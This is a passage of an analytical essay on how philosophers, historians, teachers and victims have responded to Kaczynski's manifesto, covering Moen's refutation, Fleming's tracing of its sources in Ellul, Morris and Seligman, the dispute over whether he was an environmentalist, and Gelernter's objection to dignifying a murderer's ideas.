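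This criticism rests on a misreading. The remark about the leash comes from paragraph 76, where Kaczynski is answering the suggestion that society should find ways to give people the power process. Moen inserts "to move into the wild" in square brackets after "opportunity", which changes the subject. Kaczynski discusses leaving in paragraph 73, directly after the sentence Moen quotes. He says there is very little wild country left, so most people can survive only as somebody's employee. Kelly would reply that most people don't want to leave anyway, but Kaczynski's claim is about land and jobs and requires no unusual ethics.

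The leash remark is still open to criticism. If an opportunity loses its value whenever society provides it, no reform could satisfy Kaczynski, and his claim that reform fails would be partly true by definition. Moen's charge that the standards are rigged applies better to this remark than to the point about the wilderness.

### Two futures and nothing to lose

Moen next attacks the claim that a society that keeps its technology must end in either extinction or *Brave New World*. He allows that these might be the most likely outcomes, but he finds no argument for them, and he notes that Kaczynski also says no society can predict its own behaviour over any considerable time. The second point is stronger. Some of the other futures Kaczynski described, such as the one in which artificial intelligence fails, don't fit Moen's two headings very well.

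Moen then considers whether the revolution could work. Kaczynski says the revolutionaries should destroy the factories, burn the technical books, "etc.", which Moen calls "a far-reaching 'etc.'" To prevent a recovery, the revolutionaries would presumably have to burn every advanced library, destroy every computer with a copy of Wikipedia, and imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education. They would have to do this in every country at about the same time, because by Kaczynski's reasoning any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage. Kaczynski expects a collapse in the United States to disrupt the world economy and give revolutionaries elsewhere their chance. He also wants the revolutionaries to use advanced technology themselves and then give it up, although he says elsewhere that groups that restrain themselves lose.

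Kaczynski was too cynical about society to think this plan would likely succeed, so Moen asks why he would recommend it. Moen answers that Kaczynski thought there was nothing to lose. Moen compares the revolution to an escape from a concentration camp, which is worth attempting even if it will probably fail, because everything good is outside.

A little algebra makes the reasoning clearer. Let *W* be the value of the world after a successful revolution, *F* its value after a failed one, *T* its value if technology simply continues, and *p* the chance of success. The revolution is worth attempting if

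*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *T*

If *T* is so low that even a failed revolution leaves the world no worse off, any chance of success is enough to justify attempting one. But if industrial life has real value, *F* is probably far below *T*, since a failed revolution would kill many people and leave the machines in place. Then *p* has to be large, and Kaczynski gives no reason to think it is.

Kaczynski told Skrbina in a letter that he didn't need even 90 percent certainty, which fits Moen's interpretation. Moen didn't use this letter, which is in the book he had set aside. But the letter also shows that Kaczynski was at least comparing the outcomes, so "any cost" is probably too strong.

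### The worries that survive

Moen thinks two of Kaczynski's worries remain forceful even for someone who counts the benefits of technology fairly. The first is that today's inventions will have effects nobody can predict, just as nobody could have foreseen that the printing press would trigger the Reformation. The second is that groups have an incentive to develop a technology before anyone can regulate it properly, because if they don't, their rivals will.

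Moen accepts Kaczynski's principle that control requires prediction, but he probably shouldn't. A driver can't predict every bend on an unfamiliar road but can still steer by watching the road and correcting mistakes. Societies have controlled many technologies this way after the harm became visible. The principle holds only where the first mistake is too large to correct, so the worry is most serious for the technologies that Joy and others thought could wipe out humanity.

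Moen finds it notable that people on the other side of the debate now share these worries. Besides Joy, he names Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who favour using technology to enhance human beings. Bostrom had warned that an arms race could produce powerful artificial intelligence before anyone knew how to handle it. Savulescu, writing with Ingmar Persson, had argued that human morality evolved for small groups with spears and can't cope with modern weapons. Moen writes that Savulescu thinks people are unfit for the future, whereas Kaczynski thinks the future is unfit for people. Moen also quotes Joy's concession about "some merit in the reasoning" but, like Markoff before him, omits the words that follow, "in this single passage".

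Bostrom and Savulescu want more research on existential risks, stronger institutions and more international cooperation. Savulescu also wants more surveillance and "moral enhancement", which means making people more cooperative and empathetic through social or biological methods. Moen admits that he can't easily judge whether any of this would work, but calls it far more promising than Kaczynski's plan. He is right, but that is a low standard. International cooperation has to overcome the same arms race that Moen describes, and surveillance and biological improvement are close to what Kaczynski said the system would eventually do to people. Moen thinks Kaczynski rejects such measures because he regards a life altered by technology as bad almost by definition. But Kaczynski also objected on political grounds that somebody would have to decide how to alter everyone else, and Moen doesn't answer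 that objection.

### Why Moen thinks refutation is worth the attention

Moen admits that discussing ideas spread by violence could help make violence effective. He replies that Kaczynski's ideas were already famous, and that a recent television series, *Manhunt: Unabomber*, had made them more so. He thinks it might have been best if nobody had heard of them, but the worst outcome is for many people to know them and nobody to criticise them carefully. He also thinks the ideas deserve discussion on their merits, although he finds James Q. Wilson's praise of the manifesto exaggerated.

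Moen's more ambitious reason is that philosophers could also help discourage terrorism by reconstructing dangerous arguments and showing exactly where they go wrong. He argues that societies need new ways to discourage terrorism because new weapons will let terrorists do more harm. He believes that in many cases this approach would work better than condemnation or threats of retaliation.

Moen offers no evidence that refutation has ever worked, and Kaczynski is a doubtful example because his 1971 journal shows that he wanted revenge long before he wrote the manifesto. Refuting his theory might not have stopped him, but it could still help readers who encounter the theory without already holding a grudge. Moen's careful summary probably serves those readers better than a denunciation would, although his misreading of the leash passage would give a sympathetic reader an excuse to dismiss the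 rest.

Moen ends by challenging Kaczynski's admirers either to defend his standards of evaluation or to reach his conclusion from more ordinary ones. Nobody seems to have published a full reply. BioEdge's *Remembering the Unabomber*, a short notice on a bioethics news site, called Moen's article "unusual but intriguing" and reported its thesis without contesting it.

### Other critics and other methods

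Whether Moen was the first to give these ideas careful philosophical criticism depends on what counts as philosophical. Telos, a journal of critical theory, had published an essay by the political scientist Timothy Luke in 1996 and a long one by Scott Corey in 2000. Critical theorists usually ask what a text reveals about the society that produced it, whereas Moen asks whether the manifesto's premises are true and whether its conclusion follows. Barnett's *20 Years Later* takes a third approach, common among communication scholars, and examines the manifesto as an attempt to persuade.

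These approaches can lead to different judgements of the same text. Moen calls Kaczynski's standards "highly revisionist", meaning far from what most people value. But Kaczynski's biographer Alston Chase, whom al-Gharbi (2023) quotes, thought people had ignored the manifesto because its ideas were so familiar, and called it an academic and popular cliché. Both can be right, because many educated people share Kaczynski's complaints about technology but very few would accept billions of deaths to end it.

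Peter Ludlow, who had argued against Skrbina at Rutgers and in Austin, criticized the manifesto six years before Moen. In *What the Unabomber Got Wrong* (2013), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, he called it "a smorgasbord of critical reasoning fails" and suggested giving it to introductory students as an exercise in spotting fallacies. He left identifying the fallacies to a set of slides and devoted most of the post to his own theory of alienation.

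Ludlow thinks that people are technological creatures, as beavers and spiders are, and that a beaver can't be alienated from its dam. In his view, technology alienates people when companies have "jailed" it, so that users can't open it up and see how it works. His example is Apple making the iPhone difficult to reprogram. He concludes that the problem is corporate control and that hacking is part of the answer.

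The comparison with beavers is an objection to a view Kaczynski didn't hold. Ludlow says Kaczynski found all technology since the hunter-gatherers alienating, but the manifesto accepts the village craftsman's water wheel. A beaver's dam is also small-scale technology in Kaczynski's sense, because a beaver can build it without a supply chain.

Several readers of the blog raised a more serious objection. One pointed out that most people couldn't reprogram an iPhone even if Apple helped them, because the device is too complicated. Another said that nearly all technology is jailed in Ludlow's sense, including dishwashers and even basic farming, since most farmers in history didn't know why their methods worked. If jailed technology alienates people, this reader concluded, "the Unabomber was basically right." Openness would give skilled users more control over their own devices, but they would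 still depend on chip factories and power stations, which is the kind of dependence Kaczynski complained about.

### The manifesto in the classroom

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer, taught an ethics course to about 700 computer science students at the University of California, Davis, from 2004 to 2024. In *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, a talk he gave in Norway, Rogaway (2025) said the course he took over had warned students against pirating Microsoft Word while some of them were going to work for arms manufacturers. He thought their education had taught them a comforting story in which technology is a neutral tool, life keeps improving, and better machines will fix whatever earlier ones broke. He chose difficult material to challenge that story, and his list of suitable kinds of material includes "Manifesto of a murderer".

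Rogaway's students read the manifesto over two classes in the second week of spring 2019, according to the course schedule in *ECS 188* (Rogaway, 2019). For the first class they read paragraphs 1 to 135, which contain the power process and much of the case against reform, and in class they watched the end of *Koyaanisqatsi*, a film without dialogue about modern life. For the second they finished the text and wrote a two-sentence summary of every section, and in class they took a quiz and discussed the reading. They had already read E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a 1909 story about people who depend on a machine for everything until it fails. The next class covered Ian Barbour's "Views of Technology", a survey that includes both optimists and pessimists.

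The full list of readings, Rogaway's *Beyond Computer Ethics*, also includes Joy's essay and Kurzweil's "Promise and Peril", under the heading "More Ways to Die". Neither was on the 2019 schedule, so that year's students read Kaczynski's full argument in his own words before seeing any technologist's selections from it. The summaries would have made it hard to skip the parts about revolution. Reading it may also have been personally uncomfortable, because some of Kaczynski's victims had worked with computers and these students were about to enter the same industry.

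Rogaway's method is almost the opposite of Moen's. He avoided most moral philosophy and all formal debates, made no attempt at balance, and asked whether each reading would make students feel anything. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people judge by intuition first and look for reasons afterwards. If Haidt is right, Moen's hope of arguing people out of violence looks optimistic. But Rogaway's approach is risky too, because a student moved by the manifesto may need help seeing what is wrong with it. The written assignment asked only for a summary, so any criticism had to come from the discussion. Rogaway surveyed students' attitudes to technology at the start and end of each term, but a survey of the whole course can't isolate the effect of one reading.

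Ned Hettinger's course at the College of Charleston gave students more views to debate. In a unit called "Luddism Examined", *Philosophy 150* (Hettinger, 2015) assigned Skrbina's introduction to *Technological Slavery* instead of the manifesto. The neighbouring classes covered the farmer and writer Wendell Berry on why he wouldn't buy a computer, and Dan Lyons's article "Are Luddites Confused?" The course then turned to two defenders of technology, the engineer Samuel Florman and the philosopher Bruno Latour.

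Hettinger gave the class seven questions. In the first, he asked students to identify and evaluate moral objections to reading Kaczynski. In others, he asked how far Skrbina and Kaczynski were technological determinists, whether Skrbina wanted people to live without technology, and whether the five steps of the argument held up. In his notes for the class, *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski's Technological Slavery*, Hettinger raises an objection that Moen doesn't. He asks why the low-tech life in which people evolved should be a good one, since evolution favours whatever helps people reproduce, which needn't make them happy or fulfilled.

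This is a good objection to Skrbina's version, but Kaczynski's idea of the power process partly answers it, because it would be a reason to value the older way of life whether or not it was natural. Hettinger's students would have found that answer only if they read the manifesto itself as well as Skrbina's introduction. The course's home page, Hettinger's *Nature, Technology, and Society* (2015), linked to the library's electronic copy of the whole book.

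## Scholars trace where the manifesto's ideas came from

Before Kaczynski's arrest, investigators wanted to know where the manifesto's ideas came from. The FBI worked for a while with the History of Science Society, an American scholarly association, to try to identify the author, according to *HSS, the FBI, and the Unabomber* (2024). Agents also suspected the novelist William Vollmann, who later obtained his FBI file. It listed him as suspect S-2047, and the case against him consisted largely of literary criticism, according to Harper's Magazine's *William T. Vollmann Was Suspected of Being the Unabomber* (2013). One entry noted that he and the bomber both took pride in their writing and refused editing.

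For years after the arrest, commentators kept inferring the manifesto's sources from its resemblance to other people's ideas. Sean Fleming checked their claims against Kaczynski's own papers. In "The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism", he traced the manifesto's main ideas to three academics: Jacques Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) called the paper the first extensive study of Kaczynski's ideology. Fleming's 2024 article, "Searching for Ecoterrorism", concluded that Kaczynski wasn't an environmentalist.

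### The papers from the cabin

Much of the evidence is in the Labadie Collection at the University of Michigan, which has copies of much of what the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin in 1996, including journals, notes, drafts and unpublished essays. It also has his prison letters up to the late 2010s. Researchers have had access to the papers since 2000. Pennsylvania Western University opened a second collection in 2021, with material from James Fitzgerald, a forensic linguist who worked on the case for the FBI. According to Fleming, earlier writers on Kaczynski's ideas had used neither collection.

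Fleming calls his method forensic because he works from the same evidence as the investigators. He compares the structure of Kaczynski's ideas with that of a school of thought they supposedly belong to, and he also looks for signs that Kaczynski got them there. A resemblance may suggest that he did, but showing it requires a letter, a note or a draft.

Fulano's 1996 essay set quotations from Ellul, Lewis Mumford and the manifesto side by side, and they do sound alike. Kaczynski had borrowed from Ellul, but Fleming found the resemblance to Mumford coincidental. Fleming concluded the same about Paul Goodman, the American social critic who complained in *Growing Up Absurd* (1960) that modern society gave young men too little worthwhile work. Readers could not have told the borrowing from the coincidences using the published books alone.

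It is harder to show that Kaczynski hadn't read something. Several of Fleming's negative findings rest on one document, Kaczynski's 2001 comments on Scott Corey's essay about him. Fleming admits that authors misremember their influences or play them down, but says that nothing in the archive contradicts what Kaczynski claimed. That makes the claims believable but doesn't confirm them, since Kaczynski could have read a library book without making a note of it.

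### What he took from Ellul

By technique, Ellul meant all the methods that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient available at the time, in every field of human activity. A lathe is an example, but so is a filing system, an advertising campaign or a training programme for athletes. Ellul thought that religion, custom and local variety had kept technique within limits in earlier societies. In modern society efficiency has become the main test of any method, and technique has acquired new characteristics. Four of them reappear in the manifesto:

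1. **Automatic choice.** Once people can measure that one method is more efficient than another, they adopt it, and nobody really decides.
2. **Self-augmentation.** Each advance makes others possible and creates problems that call for more technique. Progress in a given civilisation is irreversible, and it tends to be geometric.
3. **Unity.** Techniques depend on one another, so people can't keep the good ones and drop the bad.
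4. **Autonomy.** Technique follows its own rules, whatever politicians and moralists want.

Kaczynski's claim that technology is a unified system came from Ellul's idea of the unity of technique. His statement that technological progress never reverses within a given society is also close to Ellul's, and both limit the claim to a given society. He followed Ellul in treating propaganda and applied psychology as ways of fitting people to the system. Fleming notes that "the system" in the manifesto covers techniques of advertising and management as well as computers and refrigerators.

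Ellul, a Christian, was mainly concerned that technique had taken over moral and spiritual life. Kaczynski instead based his objection on biology, arguing that human beings evolved to need a kind of effort that industrial society takes away. He also judged a technology by whether it needed large organisations. That test is easier to apply to a water wheel or a refrigerator than Ellul's, which was whether efficiency had displaced every other standard.

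Of the ideas Kaczynski took from Ellul, he changed the remedy most. He had read Ellul on revolution as well as on technology and propaganda. Ellul's *Autopsy of Revolution* describes a revolution against technical society that would mean accepting less efficiency and a lower standard of living. But Ellul hoped it would come from people who had become conscious of their situation, and he rejected violence. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023), which summarises an essay by Stephen Hayward, says that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical, although Kaczynski had corresponded with him. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, honoured Ellul for helping to save French Jews.

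This change gave Kaczynski a problem that Ellul largely avoided. If technique absorbs every attempt to resist it, it should absorb a revolution too. Ellul came close to accepting this conclusion. Kaczynski needed an exception, so he relied on a crisis that would weaken the system before the revolutionaries attacked it.

### Caged animals and helpless dogs

According to Fleming, Kaczynski derived his ideas of the power process and surrogate activities from Morris and Seligman. In *The Human Zoo* (1969), Morris compared city dwellers to animals in cages. Neither has to struggle to survive, so both look for substitutes. Morris called these "survival-substitute activities", which is nearly Kaczynski's term. But Morris thought some substitutes, such as art and science, were among the best things people did, while Kaczynski thought they could rarely satisfy anyone fully.

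Seligman had studied what he called learned helplessness. In the 1960s he and Steven Maier gave some dogs electric shocks that the dogs could stop by pressing a panel. Other dogs received the same shocks but could not stop them. The researchers then put each dog in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that could stop the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, but most of the others gave up and endured the shocks. Seligman argued that people who learn that their actions make no difference can become depressed in a similar way.

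Seligman's experiments give respectable support to part of the manifesto. They suggest that control matters to people apart from what they get, which fits Kaczynski's complaint about dangers that no individual can prevent. They give much less support to the claim that comfort is harmful, because the dogs were suffering shocks they couldn't stop, which is very different from having a reliable supply of food. Seligman thought that unearned rewards might also depress people, but his main evidence was about harm. The experiments also don't show that people need to struggle for food. A job, a garden or a union could give people a sense of control without the collapse of industry.

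Kaczynski uses a third idea, oversocialisation, to describe people who have absorbed society's moral rules so thoroughly that they feel guilty about natural impulses. Fleming thinks Kaczynski probably took this idea from the French biologist René Dubos, but is less sure of this source than of the others. In a master's thesis in philosophy, Lagarde (2022) also introduces Kaczynski through Morris and Ellul.

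Fleming now calls the result "bioprimitivism". The publisher's description of Fleming (2026), *Anti-Tech*, a book due on 15 December, presents Kaczynski as a rogue social scientist who attacked the modern world from inside the scientific worldview, and says that this is why he still appeals to people. That explanation is plausible, because a reader who would dismiss a mystical complaint about machines might take seriously one that drew on evolution and experimental psychology. Kaczynski's reliance on science is somewhat ironic, since the manifesto treats science as the leading surrogate activity, but it isn't a contradiction, because a finding can be true whatever the scientist's motive.

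### Was he an environmentalist?

Political scientists have found that environmental activists often destroy property but almost never kill. Michael Loadenthal examined 11,562 illegal incidents associated with the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010, and found only four fatal attacks. In one, an animal rights activist shot the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, but said he did it to protect Muslims. Kaczynski committed the other three. Whether the rule has any clear exception therefore depends heavily on whether scholars classify Kaczynski as an environmental activist, which is why Fleming calls him a "crucial case".

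Fleming's two comparisons, of structure and of origin, allow four results:

| | Kaczynski took his ideas from environmentalists | He took them from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **His concepts are arranged like theirs** | A clear exception to the rule | An unusual environmentalist, and still a fairly strong exception |
| **His concepts are arranged differently** | A "cousin" of environmentalism, and a weak exception | Not an environmentalist, so no exception |

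Fleming shows that Kaczynski's interest in nature long predated the manifesto. Kirkpatrick Sale and the biographer Alston Chase both said something like the opposite, that he only pretended to care about nature, which would be a simple explanation for the last result. But Kaczynski wrote to The Wilderness Society in February 1969 to warn that managing wild areas for recreation would leave them no longer wild. In a 1979 essay he cited the environmental historian Roderick Nash and defined wildness as whatever organised society doesn't control. The manifesto's idea of "wild nature" comes from that definition, and it is the only core concept Fleming traces to an environmentalist source.

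Chase's best evidence was a 1978 journal entry in which Kaczynski rejected the "cult" of nature-worshippers and said that he threw cans into logged-over woods. Fleming replies that the heroes of Edward Abbey's novel *The Monkey Wrench Gang* (1975), which inspired many radical environmentalists, throw beer cans onto roads as a protest. But Fleming cites a comment that Kaczynski made about the novel in 1985, so the similarity in 1978 could be the kind of coincidence that Fleming warns other scholars about. A 2004 letter to Skrbina is better evidence. In it, Kaczynski cared more about being free of control than about the condition of the forest. He wrote that he would find more wild nature on abandoned land, even land that loggers or miners had ravaged, than in a national park, because on abandoned land he could hunt and build a shelter without supervision.

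Fleming then compares Kaczynski with three groups that people have placed him in.

Radical environmentalists, such as Earth First! members, value nonhuman life for its own sake and tend to see nature as cooperative. Kaczynski saw it as a violent struggle for survival, which made killing seem natural to him. He read their publications, and apparently used one to choose some of his targets, but he hadn't heard of Earth First! until about 1987, by which time he had been planting and mailing bombs for nearly a decade.

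Green anarchists object to every form of domination, including racism and sexism, and equality is central to their politics. Kaczynski dismissed such causes as distractions. The only major anarchist writer he seems to have read is Ellul, sometimes called a Christian anarchist, and he hadn't read Ellul on anarchism. Fleming suspects that Kaczynski took the label "anarchist" from the bombers in Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, apparently without noticing that Conrad was mocking them. In 2012 Kaczynski called his use of the label "a big, big mistake".

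Right-wing ecologists connect the protection of nature with race or nation, and usually want fewer people. In the manifesto, by contrast, Kaczynski ridicules American fears of Japan and tells revolutionaries to have as many children as they can. The historian Peter Staudenmaier placed the manifesto alongside German conservatives such as Oswald Spengler, but he admitted that there was little sign Kaczynski knew their work, and Fleming found none in the archive. The far right has still used Kaczynski. The man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 quoted him, according to ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022). In a 2020 essay, Kaczynski had called ecofascism a branch of leftism.

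Fleming's most persuasive argument is that better technology might have won over environmentalists and ecofascists, but not Kaczynski. An environmentalist might welcome technology that could stop climate change and save the remaining wilderness, as might an ecofascist if his own nation could keep it to itself. Kaczynski granted in paragraph 139 that people might one day solve environmental problems with a rational plan, but he would still have wanted to destroy the system because he didn't consider a planned environment wild.

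Kaczynski defined freedom in a way that ruled out dependence on large organisations. So even if his hostility to technology also depended on his commitment to freedom, almost no discovery about what technology can do would have persuaded him. Kevin Kelly's evidence that technology gives people more options wouldn't have persuaded him either.

Fleming excludes Kaczynski from environmentalism because of where his ideas came from and what he was trying to achieve, not simply because he killed. If killing automatically disqualified someone, the rule that environmentalists are peaceful would be true by definition and would tell us nothing. Fleming doesn't exclude the ecofascists behind several recent mass shootings, and says anyone who wants to exclude them must first study their ideas in the same way. He thinks some environmentalists will probably kill in future.

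The classification affects how people understand later attacks. Fleming wrote in his earlier article that a Mexican group inspired by Kaczynski had begun sending bombs to scientists in April 2011. That August, a mail bomb at a Monterrey Institute of Technology campus injured two scientists and perforated one's lung, according to Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025), a review of Mauro Lubrano's book on anti-technology extremism. GNET, a research network on extremism, also classifies the attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as anti-technology violence. Classifying these attacks as environmentalism would lead people to expect attacks on loggers and oil companies and to overlook the scientists and technology executives who are most at risk.

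### Barnett's environmental extremist

Brett Barnett, who teaches communication at Slippery Rock University, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2015. He called Kaczynski the "ultimate embodiment" of an environmental extremist who acts alone, and read the manifesto as an attempt to rouse others like him. Barnett applied Herbert Simons's theory that leaders of a social movement have to attract and organise followers, get the wider society to adopt their ideology, and respond to resistance, and he found all three in the manifesto.

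Barnett's account of the rhetoric is often good. For example, he notices that Kaczynski had to reach a mass audience without using the technology he opposed, and had to win over people who used that technology every day. Kaczynski addressed the first problem by allowing revolutionaries to use modern technology only to attack the system, and the second by telling them to blame a powerful elite and not the public. But a theory about how leaders persuade followers can't show which movement a leader belongs to. Barnett assumes from the start that the movement was radical environmentalism, though he says in a note that none of the manifesto's section titles mention the environment.

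The two scholars even draw opposite conclusions from the same document. After Kaczynski's arrest, agents found a piece called "Suggestions for Earth First!ers from FC" among his papers. Barnett, who relied on Chase's description of it, treats it as an attempt to enlist an ally. Fleming read the piece itself, in which Kaczynski urges the group to get out of the woods and attack the structures that keep the system running, and says that its journal should give at least half its space to subjects such as genetic engineering and computers. An ally who already agreed with him wouldn't have needed this advice, so he was trying to change what Earth First! was for.

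Barnett is more convincing about the manifesto's readers, since environmentalists could admire it whether or not Kaczynski was one of them. Somebody handed out a flyer at an Earth First! gathering in 1997 suggesting that people might come to see him as a "warrior-prophet". Barnett also points to the Earth Liberation Front, whose American cells burned buildings and equipment in the years after the manifesto appeared. These attacks are weak evidence of the manifesto's influence, because radical environmentalists had sabotaged property long before 1995, and the group made a point of not hurting anyone.

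The environmentalist label goes back to the 1990s. A 1996 article in the NCJRS library said Kaczynski saw the bombings as the logical result of a movement that distrusted humanity and technology. Fleming says that conservative commentators called him an environmentalist partly to get back at the left for blaming Republicans for the Oklahoma City bombing. Tony Snow, a Fox News host, compared the manifesto to a book by Al Gore two days after the Post printed it. Fleming calls the label more a fabrication than an honest mistake. That may be true of some commentators, but Kaczynski did exalt wild nature and read radical environmentalist papers, so an honest reader could easily have made the same mistake.

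### What Kurzweil, Joy and Kelly credited to him

Much of what the technologists found striking in the manifesto was older than they suggested.

| Idea | Who took it from Kaczynski | Earlier author |
|---|---|---|
| People can't separate technology's good parts from its bad parts | Kurzweil, Kelly | Ellul |
| Technology amplifies itself and escapes political control | Kelly | Ellul |
| People slowly become unable to do without machines | Kurzweil, Joy, Kelly | Samuel Butler, E. M. Forster |

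Kurzweil could have made the same argument by citing Ellul instead of paragraph 121 of the manifesto. In 1954, Ellul also described technical progress as geometric, which anticipates part of Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns.

The source of the quoted passage is less certain. Butler wrote in 1863 that people were becoming more subservient to machines day by day, but he didn't explain the process as Kaczynski does. Ellul's account in *The Technological Society* is closer, though it concerns human experts rather than computers. Politicians nominally make the decisions, but they can only accept the experts' solution or reject it at their own risk. Kaczynski may have adapted this, since he knew the book well. By Fleming's standards, though, the parallel doesn't prove that he did without a note or draft connecting the two passages.

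The manifesto's debts to earlier writers weaken Kelly's use of it most and Joy's least, since Joy conceded only a narrow point. Kelly quoted Kaczynski for a view of technology that was largely Ellul's, and he left out the power process, the idea in which Kaczynski had combined his sources in a new way. Fleming thinks that this combination, together with the plan for revolution, made Kaczynski the founder of a new kind of radicalism. None of the technologists wanted the revolution, which makes it harder to see why they needed to draw on Kaczynski.

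Later critics of technology have gone directly to the older writers. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth draws on Ellul, Simone Weil and others in *Against the Machine* (2025). Bridge's review criticizes him for also using Spengler and René Guénon without telling readers that their admirers include some of the darker movements in current politics.

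## Should a murderer's text be engaged at all?

In 1993, one of Kaczynski's bombs maimed David Gelernter, the Yale computer scientist and friend whose injuries Joy mentions in his essay. Gelernter thought it was wrong to treat Kaczynski as a thinker at all, wherever his ideas came from, and said so in print before Kurzweil, Joy or Kelly had published anything about the manifesto.

### Gelernter's refusal

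In April 1995, Gelernter received a letter from the bomber the day another bomb killed Gilbert Murray. *The Unabomber and David Gelertner* (Levy, 1995) reports that he sent it to the FBI unopened. Gelernter said he didn't care what message the bomber had for him, and that he would call the man evil but not insane. In *Unabomber*, an essay he wrote for Time after the arrest, he said that to "dignify with analysis the thinking of violent criminals" had always struck him as low and contemptible.

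In *Drawing life*, a short memoir of his recovery, Gelernter (1997) also seems to have opposed printing the manifesto. Brian Lamb, who interviewed him about the book for C-SPAN, summed up page 120 in his own copy as "I would have told them--don't publish". Gelernter's larger complaint is that the press called the bomber a genius, sick and fascinating, but never evil. He writes that "our best line of defense against crime is to hate it", in a passage that Attarian (1998), in *Drawing Life*, quotes with approval. He blames the loss of that hatred on intellectuals, who he says took over the elite universities in the 1960s and made tolerance almost the only virtue.

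Reviewers disagreed about this theory. Kirkus Reviews' *Drawing Life* called the book a "peculiar rant" and said Gelernter had held nearly all the opinions in it for decades. The Mises Review's *The Left's Favorite Killer* (1998) was much friendlier, but still asked whether Americans really were indifferent to terrorism, a fair question given that their country hunted one bomber for 17 years.

Gelernter made his best case in *Unresolved Evil* (Washington Examiner, 1998), an essay he wrote for The Weekly Standard after the plea bargain. He grants that the police response succeeded but argues that the moral response failed. He thinks a community has to denounce evil publicly, in its trials, editorials and university courses, because people need to hear it. Instead, Harvard had put "Unabomber" on the reading list for a literature course, alongside Rousseau, Kant and Foucault.

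Gelernter objects that Kaczynski made the list "not despite his vicious crimes but because of them". Kaczynski bombed people to win attention for his ideas, and Harvard gave him that attention. Gelernter doesn't object to reading bad men in general. He had praised the books of Norman Mailer, who stabbed his wife but didn't do it to find readers.

Gelernter gives no evidence about the teacher's reasons. The course was about reading the eighteenth century through twentieth-century eyes, so a modern attack on progress could be useful alongside Rousseau. He also says that no serious person had ever called the manifesto well argued or well written, though James Q. Wilson had called it both in The New York Times earlier that year. But Gelernter is right that without the bombs no teacher would have had a manifesto to assign. That is enough to support an argument about rewards, even if the teacher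 chose the text for its content.

David Gelernter was less strict about other people's curiosity than his essay in Time suggests. In C-SPAN's *Drawing Life* (1997), he told Brian Lamb that the bomber was a legitimate topic of interest and that he was glad the FBI had thought about the man at length. Gelernter himself felt "overwhelming revulsion" and couldn't keep his mind on him.

### Six uses of the same author

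How far Gelernter's objection reaches depends on what each writer did with the text.

| | What he used | How he named the author | Reason he gave | How he handled the violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Three paragraphs on intelligent machines and most of one on medicine | After the long passage, over the page | It describes technology's harms persuasively, and he agreed with much of it | Condemns it when an invented reader brings it up |
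| Joy, 2000 | The same three paragraphs on machines | In the sentence after the passage | He saw some merit in the reasoning and felt compelled to confront it | Describes the deaths and Gelernter's injury at once |
| Kelly, 2009 and 2010 | Long extracts from across the manifesto | Before quoting him | It argues for technology's autonomy better than he often can | Calls him a convicted bomber and says the bombing was wrong |
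| Skrbina, 2010 | The manifesto, with essays and letters | As the author of the book he introduces | The ideas challenge the modern world view | Calls the tactics deplorable but describes the crimes sympathetically |
| Moen, 2019 | The whole argument | In his title, as the Unabomber | The ideas were famous and nobody had criticised them carefully | Treats it as a conclusion to refute |
| Fleming, 2021 and 2024 | The ideas and the private papers | In the title of the 2021 article, as the Unabomber | Other scholars had misidentified the ideology | Treats it as something the ideology helps to explain |

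Kurzweil, Joy, Kelly and Skrbina thought part of the text was true and wanted readers to agree. Moen wanted to refute it, and Fleming wanted to know what kind of ideology it was. Gelernter's remark about analysis counts against all six, but his argument about Harvard counts much more strongly against people who give Kaczynski their approval.

### Does it matter who wrote it?

The usual defence is that an argument's truth doesn't depend on its author. If people are going to drift into dependence on machines, they will do so whoever predicted it. This is correct, and it fits the quoted passage especially well, because Kaczynski doesn't ask readers to trust him on any facts there. He supposes that computer scientists succeed and draws inferences that anyone can check.

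It fits other parts of the manifesto less well. When Kaczynski describes how people in earlier societies felt about disease, he chooses and interprets evidence that most readers don't know. They have to rely partly on his judgement, and a man who thought his cause was worth killing for may not have weighed the evidence evenly. That possibility is a reason to check the claim rather than reject it.

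The best reply to the defence is that the manifesto is more than an argument. Kaczynski killed people to get it read, and says so in paragraph 96, so treating it as an ordinary essay leaves out how it reached its readers. A critic might go further and say that the killing follows from the argument, so anyone who accepts the argument would have to accept the killing too.

Kaczynski's letter to Gelernter, which Gelernter refused to read, is evidence against that further claim. In his book *Mirror Worlds*, Gelernter had predicted that people would one day consult detailed software models of hospitals and whole cities. Kaczynski wrote, as Levy quotes the letter, that such things were inevitable "only because techno-nerds like you make them inevitable", and that without computer scientists there would be no progress in computer science. The manifesto says nearly the opposite, that technology advances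 through countless choices and no individual counts for much. On that view, maiming one professor changes nothing. But if people do steer technology, as the letter implies, Kaczynski has much less reason to call reform hopeless. His theory therefore gives him no good reason for choosing Gelernter, and publicity is the only justification left.

So a reader can accept the quoted passage without excusing anything Kaczynski did. But the defence shows only that people may believe one of his ideas, not that they should print 600 words of his prose, which is the kind of attention Gelernter complained about.

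### Readers as a reward

One argument against engaging the text is that doing so could encourage more killing. If an attacker can't get readers peacefully, but newspapers, authors and universities supply them after he kills, other people with something to say may notice that killing worked. Kaczynski's 1971 journal shows that he was also acting out of revenge, but that doesn't matter much to this argument, because later attackers need only believe that killing got him an audience.

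Before the manifesto appeared, journalists worried about whether to print it. Reporters for Time wrote in 1995 that printing it might invite copycats, but that refusing might make the newspapers look like accomplices if the bomber killed again. According to Poynter (2015), many journalists and media critics opposed publication as a surrender to blackmail. Everette Dennis, who ran a media studies centre, said his instinct was that publishing it was a very bad idea.

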